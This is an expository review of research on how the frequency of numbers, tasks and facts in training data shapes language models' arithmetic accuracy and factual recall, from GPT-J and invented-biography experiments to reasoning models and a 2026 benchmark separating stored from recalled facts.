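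The argument works only if the common and rare questions were equally hard, and they probably weren't. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, so the most frequent tenth of first numbers presumably includes several like 1, 2 and 10. Even someone who has mastered multiplication will make more mistakes on 87 × 46 than on 10 × 46.

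The difference between multiplication and addition fits this explanation. Larger numbers make multiplication much harder, but adding 87 is only slightly harder than adding 12, and the gap for addition was less than a quarter of the gap for multiplication. Including the answer in the count may make the problem worse, since small products are both easier to compute and more common in text.

Difficulty is unlikely to be the full explanation. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although the two numbers are almost the same size. The number 24 appears more often in the Pile, but it also has many more factors than 23, which is prime, so this pair alone can't show whether frequency caused the difference.

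The published version of the study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), used all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. With two examples, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication fell to 25.5%, and the gap between common and rare numbers was 69.2 points. For addition, accuracy was 80.6% and the gap rose to 29.2 points. The main finding held when the questions changed, but the size of the addition gap depended heavily on the choice of questions.

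This version also added a control for memorisation. The researchers removed questions whose numbers often appear together, which should have eliminated the correlation with frequency if GPT-J were simply repeating sums it had read. A strong correlation remained, so memorised sums can't explain all of it. But this control does not account for difficulty, because small and round numbers are easier to multiply even in unfamiliar combinations. Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the gap, and they warned that there might be other explanations.

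There is also a problem with the measure itself, because a model that gets almost everything wrong must have a small gap. The most frequent tenth of questions can't contain more correct answers than the whole set does, so its accuracy is at most ten times the overall accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted weeks to days correctly 1% of the time, and the gap based on counts that included the answer was 10 points, the largest possible.

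Razeghi and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy usually grew as they added examples to the prompt, and was larger in GPT-J than in the smaller models. They took the growth as a further sign that the model was following patterns in its training data, but some of it was bound to happen as accuracy rose from near zero. A model with 100% accuracy has no gap, whether or not frequency affects it. The result for decades is good evidence that GPT-J had learned to add a zero, but it would look the same if common numbers were still slightly easier for the model.

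### Tasks matched for difficulty

A better test compares a common task with a rare one that is no harder. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected training on next-word prediction, also called autoregression, to affect a model's answers even in tasks with a single correct answer, because an unsure model will favour text that is probable in general.

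The clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums often use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 seems no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain this result.

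In another test, closer to arithmetic, the researchers asked the models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the first formula and never on the second. When the researchers chose inputs so that both formulas had the same set of answers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the first and 0% on the second, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. Both formulas need one multiplication and one addition, so they are at least similarly difficult. A model may also have memorised some temperature conversions, which would help only with the first.

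The size of the effect depended on the difference in frequency. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending.

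These comparisons concern how common a task is. McCoy and colleagues also tested the effect of how common a number is, as Razeghi's team had, by having models count the words or characters in lists of up to 100 items. Accuracy depended on both the length of the list and how often that length appears as a number in web text, but frequency was the better predictor. When GPT-4 counted words, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for length.

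To control for the size of the numbers, the researchers then compared numbers that were at least twice as common as their neighbours one or two away with those neighbours. The models were much more accurate when the correct count was the more common number.

This is the control that Razeghi's study lacked, but it matches size and not roundness. A list of 30 letters is no easier to count than a list of 29, but a model that loses count and guesses a round number will be right more often when the true count is round. GPT-4 answered 30 for both a list of 30 letters and a list of 29. So the result is good evidence that models favour common answers, and weaker evidence that they handle common numbers better.

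Common inputs, as opposed to common answers, had little effect on accuracy in most rule-based tasks. One exception was encoding text by shifting each letter 13 places, where GPT-4 scored 21% on the most probable sentences and 11% on the least probable. The effect was much larger for birthdays, which no rule can supply. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least. McCoy and colleagues suggest that when common inputs do help on a rule-based task, the model may have partly memorised individual cases, as it must with birthdays.

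The later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the study to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy. It claims only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. In most of the experiments, the models had to answer directly, and the researchers acknowledge that letting a model work through the steps first can raise accuracy a lot.

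### How frequency might affect a calculation

Even a model that has memorised no sums could do better on common numbers if it represents them more precisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied embeddings, the lists of values that a model uses to represent tokens. They could recover a number from its embedding almost perfectly in a range of open models. The remaining imprecision explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to follow a regular pattern reduced those errors. If the less precise embeddings belong mostly to less common numbers, this would explain part of the gap Razeghi found between common and rare numbers.

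*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* gives related evidence from facts such as capitals, for which it found linear formulas mainly when the type of fact was common. The quality of a formula correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subjects appeared overall (0.66). For GPT-J, the model in Razeghi's main experiments, the threshold for a good formula was about 2,000 joint appearances. The study did not cover sums, so it supports a general link between frequency and representation but does not show that this link causes arithmetic errors.

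### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers train them to do this better with reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI released that September.

The gap had almost disappeared with o1, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five original tasks, including the two linear formulas. But o1 got most of these questions right, which left little room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12, unless the hidden sentence was very probable.

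The researchers also measured how much reasoning text o1 wrote, which can reveal differences even when accuracy is close to 100%. When o1 had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, it was right every time. With second letters it was right 99.9% of the time, but it wrote far more before answering. For the linear formulas, it wrote almost the same amount. Arithmetic was thus one of the tasks where the researchers found no remaining effect of task frequency on either accuracy or the amount of reasoning text.

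The model o1 still did better when the correct answer was probable. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% when the hidden sentence was improbable to 92% when it was probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this effect could arise while the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

More recent work on arithmetic gives only indirect evidence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of up to ten digits and allowing 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. They did worst on base 7 multiplication, where they failed to solve an average of 40% of the problems.

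Multiplication follows the same rules in base 7 as in base 10, and base 7 has a smaller multiplication table to learn, so its rarity in training text is a plausible reason for the failures. Another is that a model may convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which adds steps where it can make errors. The experiment did not compare common and rare numbers within the same base, so it is closer to McCoy's tests than to Razeghi's.

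The confusion between size and frequency has also persisted. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, changed the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems, and its creators took the resulting drop in accuracy as a sign that models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only 8. It also found that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers.

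Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a problem containing 5 and 200 scores about 0.7 + 2.3 = 3. After they adjusted for this score, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They note that larger numbers are harder to process because they have more digits, and are also likely to be rarer in training data. Because the score combines the two, it can't be used to tell which one matters. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. The models were all fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

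None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so they don't show how much frequency still matters for those models. A high score on a hard mathematics test wouldn't show this either, unless the test included the same problems with both common and rare numbers. Even then, if a model got nearly everything right, its accuracy could differ only slightly between the two. Some of o1's remaining sensitivity to frequency appeared in how much work it needed to reach an answer, which accuracy doesn't measure.

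A direct test would give a current model pairs of calculations that match in size, roundness and number of steps but differ in how common their numbers are. It would have to compare both accuracy and reasoning length, and prevent the model from using a program to do the calculation.

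## Training on invented biographies: how many repetitions a fact needs

To find out how many repetitions a fact needs, Kandpal's team deleted documents from a web corpus. Inventing people gives researchers much finer control, because they can choose each fact's wording and the text around it as well as its frequency. The model can't have learned the answer anywhere else, and it can guess correctly only by chance because the researchers draw each detail at random.

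When a model correctly answers a question about a real person, such as where Abraham Lincoln was born, we can't be certain whether it learned the fact from a biography or from the same question and answer in its training data.

Much of this work follows a design by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Models trained this way usually have well under a billion parameters, and the text is far more uniform than the web. The general patterns are therefore more likely than the exact numbers to carry over to large models.

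### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies of all the invented people, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of those people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half.

When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Even a model with 682 million parameters failed on the questions after 1,350 exposures to each biography. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, whether in a new document or in another pass over an old one.

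Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. Different wordings alone raised it to 41%. Five shuffled copies of the same sentences raised it to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the probes could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when their accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sentences before it instead of from the person's name. A question supplies the name without those sentences, so the model has little information from which to predict the answer. With five varied biographies, the probes could read nearly all the details as soon as the name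 appeared.

The 9.7% figure probably overstates the problem for real models. When some people in the corpus had many different biographies, as celebrities do, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. Including the questions about half of the people in pretraining, instead of adding them afterward, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Web text contains both celebrities and questions with answers, so large models can probably retrieve some facts that appear in their training data in only one wording.

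### Two bits per parameter

A fact that could have taken any of n equally likely values contains log₂ n bits of information, so a birthday without the year contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that gives the correct birthday a probability of q has stored 8.5 + log₂ q bits. That is all 8.5 bits if it is certain, 7.5 if it gives the correct date a 50% chance, and none if it gives every date the same chance.

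In a later part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) added up this information, including that in names, across populations of invented people and divided the total by the model's number of parameters. Each person's details, excluding the name, amounted to about 47.6 bits. The populations ranged from 10,000 to 10 million people, and the models from 1 million to 500 million parameters.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they could store about 1 bit per parameter.

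At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the model can store at most about 235 million birthdays, or about 118 million if it has seen each one only 100 times. These limits assume that it stores no grammar or other facts. They also leave out the names that go with the birthdays, and if each name took as many bits as a date, the limits would fall by half.

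The 2-bit figure held for models of different depths and widths, and rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce it. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stored about 1.3 times less per parameter, counting all their parameters.

Experiments with other kinds of data give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a test with random labels, though it reports this as what its models achieved, not as an upper limit. These figures would put the limit for a billion parameters between about 90 million and 420 million birthdays. Neither experiment measured facts that a model can retrieve when asked, so the 2-bit figure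 is the most relevant here, but it is only a rough guide.

Rough estimates suggest that the largest models have plenty of room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. If GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters, as Li estimates, it could hold about 700 times as much. Li also cites a 2024 estimate that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, given 100 passes over the data. It is less clear whether training fills the available space with rare facts.

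### How recall develops during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models saw some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, either word for word or reworded each time. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the models gave to key phrases.

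The probability rose soon after each exposure and then declined. Each doubling of the time since the last exposure removed roughly the same share of the gain. Exact repeats produced larger gains than rewordings did, but their gains faded faster, and the two had reached similar levels by the end of the experiment.

If a fact comes up again before the gain has disappeared, the gains accumulate. If the gap is longer, the model starts again from nothing at each exposure. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the "learnability threshold", and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train. But they estimated the threshold by extending the fitted decline to zero. They did not test facts at longer intervals, and they acknowledge that the true threshold may differ.

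The estimated threshold also depended on the model and how it was trained. Cutting the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes in each step) from 2,048 to 128 made the threshold dozens of times shorter. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a new fact than a 1-billion-parameter one. A model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had read 170 billion.

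Early in training, a model may not recall any individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models quickly learned how common each city, university and employer was overall. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the level achievable by knowing only these frequencies. They began to recall particular people's details only after this plateau.

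The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the models were developing attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses for each prediction. To recall a fact about a person, the model has to use the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau. If some people appear very often, the model can apparently learn from them how to look up a name, then apply this to everyone else. When the frequencies followed a power law, the plateau was shortest for exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. But with uneven frequencies, the rarest people take longer to learn once recall has begun. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. Common facts may thus help a model learn rare ones,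 which would also explain part of the celebrity effect.

Hallucinations appeared at the same time as recall. During the plateau, the models' predictions for people outside the training data followed the overall frequencies, which is the best possible guess about someone unseen. Once the models could recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside it. On average, they were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data. These hallucinations come from overconfidence, whereas the theory of unavoidable hallucination is about models that remain calibrated.

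Zucchet and colleagues also found it hard to add new people by fine-tuning. In the first few hundred steps, the models lost much of the information they had learned about the original people and gained very little about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new training data only partly solved this.

### Thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing

Biographies are only a small part of a real corpus, so *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of invented biographies and web text.

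A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% or less of the training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when that share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, went from near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

More training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person, three times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach full capacity. The model should have had enough room, since it could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, and 320,000 people would need about 15 million at 47.6 bits per person, the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li's data.

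Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. A model can use its capacity to store facts about people or to store patterns that help it predict web text, and the best use is whichever reduces the loss most per bit. Storing one bit about a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the whole corpus. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A·M^(−α), plus a constant, then one more bit of capacity reduces it by αA·M^(−α−1). The fact is worth storing only if f is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is

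f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Each additional pattern helps it less, so rarer facts become worth storing.

To test the formula, the researchers made some of the 10,000 invented people appear far more often than others in the training data, then measured the threshold frequency for learning at several model sizes. The loss on web text predicted an exponent of 1.283, and the measured value was 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. If the trend held from 70 million parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 8,000. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests why large models can learn facts that appear far too rarely for the small models in these experiments.

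The pattern also appeared in real models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Larger models could answer PopQA questions about less popular subjects. The popularity a subject needed fell roughly as a power law of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

Invented biographies make these thresholds look unusually sharp because all the facts are equally common and equally hard to learn, so the model starts learning them together. In real text, different kinds of fact would have different thresholds, and average accuracy would rise more smoothly, as it does on trivia questions. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for the systematic task of calculating the slope of the line between two points. A small model may therefore fail to learn even a learnable rule if examples of it are too rare.

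The theory implies that removing facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. In one test, a 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million people recalled almost nothing. When the researchers kept a random 56% of the people, without reducing the share of training text given to biographies, the model recalled about 40% of the original facts. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites a separate finding that pruning training data can help a model use limited memory better.

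### Telling the causes apart

Limited capacity, forgetting and a lack of varied wording would each make a model more accurate on facts that appear more often in its training data. A rare fact is less worth storing when capacity is limited, has longer gaps between exposures in which it can be forgotten, and usually appears in fewer wordings. These disadvantages occur together in web text, so studies of trivia questions can't separate their effects.

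Wording is the easiest explanation to isolate. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 experiment kept the model and training settings the same and changed only the variety of the biographies, which raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. If wording is the problem, a model should be able to complete the original sentence but fail to answer a question about it. Wording can't explain the thresholds that Gu's team found. They varied the sentences and their order at every exposure, and they tested the models only on completing sentences like those in the training text.

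Capacity is harder to distinguish from forgetting. When Gu's team removed some of the biographies, the remaining people came up more often, which made them more worth storing but also shortened the gaps between exposures. The threshold changed with model size at close to the predicted rate, which favours the capacity explanation. But Chang's team found that larger models also gain more from each exposure, so forgetting might produce a similar pattern.

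Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that the length of the gaps between exposures can't be the whole explanation. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk and gave the model 100 exposures to each useful one. In one version, the junk described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The model stored about one-twentieth as much useful information as it did without junk. In another version, the gaps were just as long, but the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, and it did no harm.

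The model had learned almost nothing about the junk people, so they had not simply filled its memory either. The damage shrank with more training. With junk, the model stored about a third as much after 300 exposures, and about 77% as much after 1,000, as it did after 100 exposures without junk. A plausible explanation is interference, in which training on each detail that never recurs disturbs what the model has already learned.

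When every useful biography began with a special marker, much as a web page comes with its site's address, the loss after 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned that text with the marker was worth remembering, although the researchers never told it what the marker meant.

The number of repetitions a fact needs varied across these experiments. With 100 exposures, models reached half of their full capacity when the corpus was clean but stored very little when it was full of junk. Even 3,000 exposures were too few for a small model that was also learning from web text.

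*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), lists several other possible causes, including tokenisers that split rare names into many pieces and sampling methods that discard improbable words when a model generates text.

### Rewriting documents to teach rare facts

A developer can repeat a rare fact in varied wording by having a language model rewrite the documents that contain it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this uses very little extra capacity. When a LLaMA 2 model wrote 40 versions of each biography, models trained on them stored nearly as many bits per parameter as before. The small decline probably came from irrelevant details that LLaMA 2 had added.

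Rewriting facts in another format may sometimes take up extra model capacity. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model learned facts about roughly 15,000 invented people from both biographies and question-answer pairs. The two formats competed for capacity even though they contained the same facts. The model learned the question format almost perfectly, partly by learning the biographies less well.

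Gu and colleagues reduced real Wikipedia biographies to one line each, with the person's name, birth date and occupation. They added these lines to the original text while keeping the total share of biographical data fixed. When the added lines equaled 10% of the original text, the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many.

Models need more varied text to learn from longer documents. A method called EntiGraph lists the people, places and ideas in a text, then has a language model write about how they relate. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), researchers used it to turn 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the result. Accuracy on questions about the source text kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of new text, while simple rephrasing soon stopped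 helping. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on the EntiGraph text gave 80% of the improvement that came from letting the model consult the documents while answering.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline or writing quiz questions, and then carry them out to produce new training text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles in different forms, then tested it on 3,449 difficult questions whose answers are in those articles.

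| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, without knowing the type of test | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, knowing the type of test | 66.3% |

The untrained model scored 65.9% with the relevant article in its prompt, so Active Reading did about as well as giving it the text. Lin's team found that the generated questions covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading's output did, so answer coverage does not explain the method's advantage. Active Reading's text was more varied, which fits the earlier results on invented people, but the team did not test the effect of variety separately.

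The gains were much smaller on a larger body of knowledge. Those articles were only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding other articles to the training set made the model substantially worse at answering the original questions. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text largely fixed this in tests. Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens of new text. They trained the model on this text four times, along with an equal amount of ordinary text.

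The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3% for the original Llama. It beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama model (17.1%) and nearly matched the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%). Its gain on TriviaQA, a test of more ordinary trivia, was small, from 64.3% to 68.5%.

WikiExpert still failed on more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions, but too few repetitions is probably not the main reason. A trillion tokens spread over 6 million articles is about 167,000 tokens per article. If an average article has around 1,000 tokens, that is about 170 rewrites, or nearly 700 exposures over four passes. This is close to the number that filled Allen-Zhu and Li's models, although not every rewrite would include every fact. By their estimate, 8 billion parameters should also be enough to hold everything in Wikipedia. Competition from the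 other training text may explain some of the failures, as it did in Gu's experiments. Some SimpleQA answers may also be missing from Wikipedia, and rewriting can't teach facts that the source documents lack.

Generating so much text takes a lot of compute, so *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive method for specialised documents such as manuals. During training, the method replaces some of the input tokens with random ones but keeps the original text as the target. The model trains on a slightly different version of the document on each pass, without another model having to rewrite it.

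## Frontier models in 2026: facts stored but not always recalled

Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could recite a biography almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in 13 models of various sizes, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Given the opening of a Wikipedia page, these two could supply the next fact 95% to 98% of the time. Without that text, and without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts.

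The researchers, who work at Google and the Technion in Israel, conclude that the main obstacle to factual accuracy in such models is now recall rather than storage. The evidence is fairly good for facts from Wikipedia, but the study did not test truly rare facts.

### Ten questions about one fact

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts, with ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

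Two of the tasks test whether a model has stored the fact, which the researchers call encoding. In one, the model reads the start of the band's Wikipedia page, which names the other three founders and breaks off at "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name. The other gives the same text and asks who the bassist was. The model must complete both tasks without reasoning, so that it can't work out the name from other facts.

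Four more tasks leave out the Wikipedia text. Two forward questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians. One is worded like the page and the other more casually. Two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The model answers all four with and without reasoning. The remaining tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions, which test whether the model recognises the answer.

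Each model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The grade is the fraction of answers that are correct, not counting partial answers or replies such as "I don't know". A model passes if its grade is above 0.5.

Suppose a model correctly completes the Love and Money passage six times out of eight. Its grade is 0.75, so it has encoded the fact, even if it fails the other encoding task. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass all four questions that come without the text. Passing them without reasoning is called direct recall. If it names Paterson correctly but keeps answering the reversed questions with "Deacon Blue", it doesn't count as knowing the fact. It then tries again with reasoning, and if it still fails, this is a recall failure.

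A fact counts as an encoding failure when the model fails both encoding tasks and can't answer the questions even with reasoning. A model can also fail the encoding tasks but pass all four questions after reasoning, perhaps by inference or an educated guess. This happened for about 1% of facts or fewer in every model except GPT-5-mini, where it happened for 3.2%.

### What the percentages measure

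All figures in this table are shares of the facts that the researchers could grade, which was nearly every fact for the strongest models.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
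| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 had encoded but could not directly recall 33.7% of all the facts. Reasoning recovered 21.5 of those 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recovered 14.9 of 25.8 points, or 58%. The study's range of 40% to 65% for models trained to reason is therefore a share of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, not of all facts.

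The choice of denominator also affects what the study shows about model size. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter one, so recall improved with size, at least in the Gemma family. It was 74% in Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues point out that recall failures became more common as the Gemma models grew, and suggest that larger models store more without necessarily getting better at recall. But larger models also have more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

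### Rare subjects and reversed questions

The researchers had no document counts for these models, so they used Wikipedia page views instead, comparing facts from the least popular fifth of pages with facts from the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from unpopular pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% from unpopular pages and 84.6% from popular ones. The gap was about 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall. Reasoning improved recall more for facts from unpopular pages, which reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points.

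Reversed questions were harder for every model but one. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know, and failed in both directions for another 15% to 30%. The wording of the questions made no significant difference.

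Earlier research showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A, a problem known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues argue against one explanation, that the model never learns the link from B to A, because reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than forward ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models.

### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

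A question like "Who was the bassist?" has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash that it helps for two reasons.

Reasoning improves recall partly because writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected version of the SimpleQA test, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

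The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier for the model to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, minus the statement that revealed the answer. It still answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

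This method can also introduce errors, because the model may invent some of the related facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. A difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

In Calderon's study, models trained to reason also gave correct answers more consistently across the eight attempts, so their gains did not come only from lucky guesses among more varied answers. The Gemma models had no such training, and asking them to think step by step made them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently.

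Reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the reasoning models had not encoded, which supports the idea that reasoning mainly helps recall. For the strongest models, this comparison uses very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had only about 40 facts it had not encoded. Encoded facts may also be easier to guess.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides some evidence against a general benefit from reasoning. It tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on past share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve their answers. Calderon's team switched reasoning on or off, while this study varied the amount, so the results could differ because the first small amount may provide most of the benefit. Lottery numbers also have few related facts that could help a model recall them.

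The type of reasoning may matter more than the amount. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models better at recalling facts, while one model's average reasoning length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens.

### Does passing the encoding test show that a fact is stored?

The Wikipedia text in the encoding tasks averages 116 words and contains many clues. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from these clues, and the results suggest that they mostly succeeded. Gemma 3 1B, given the same clues, passed for only 14% of the facts. Larger models guess better, but guessing alone seems unlikely to get them to 95%.

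A bigger problem is that a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the questions are no harder for it than the encoding tasks. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the reported gap must come from the definitions. If only the two forward questions counted, GPT-5's direct recall would rise from 65% of encoded facts to 83%.

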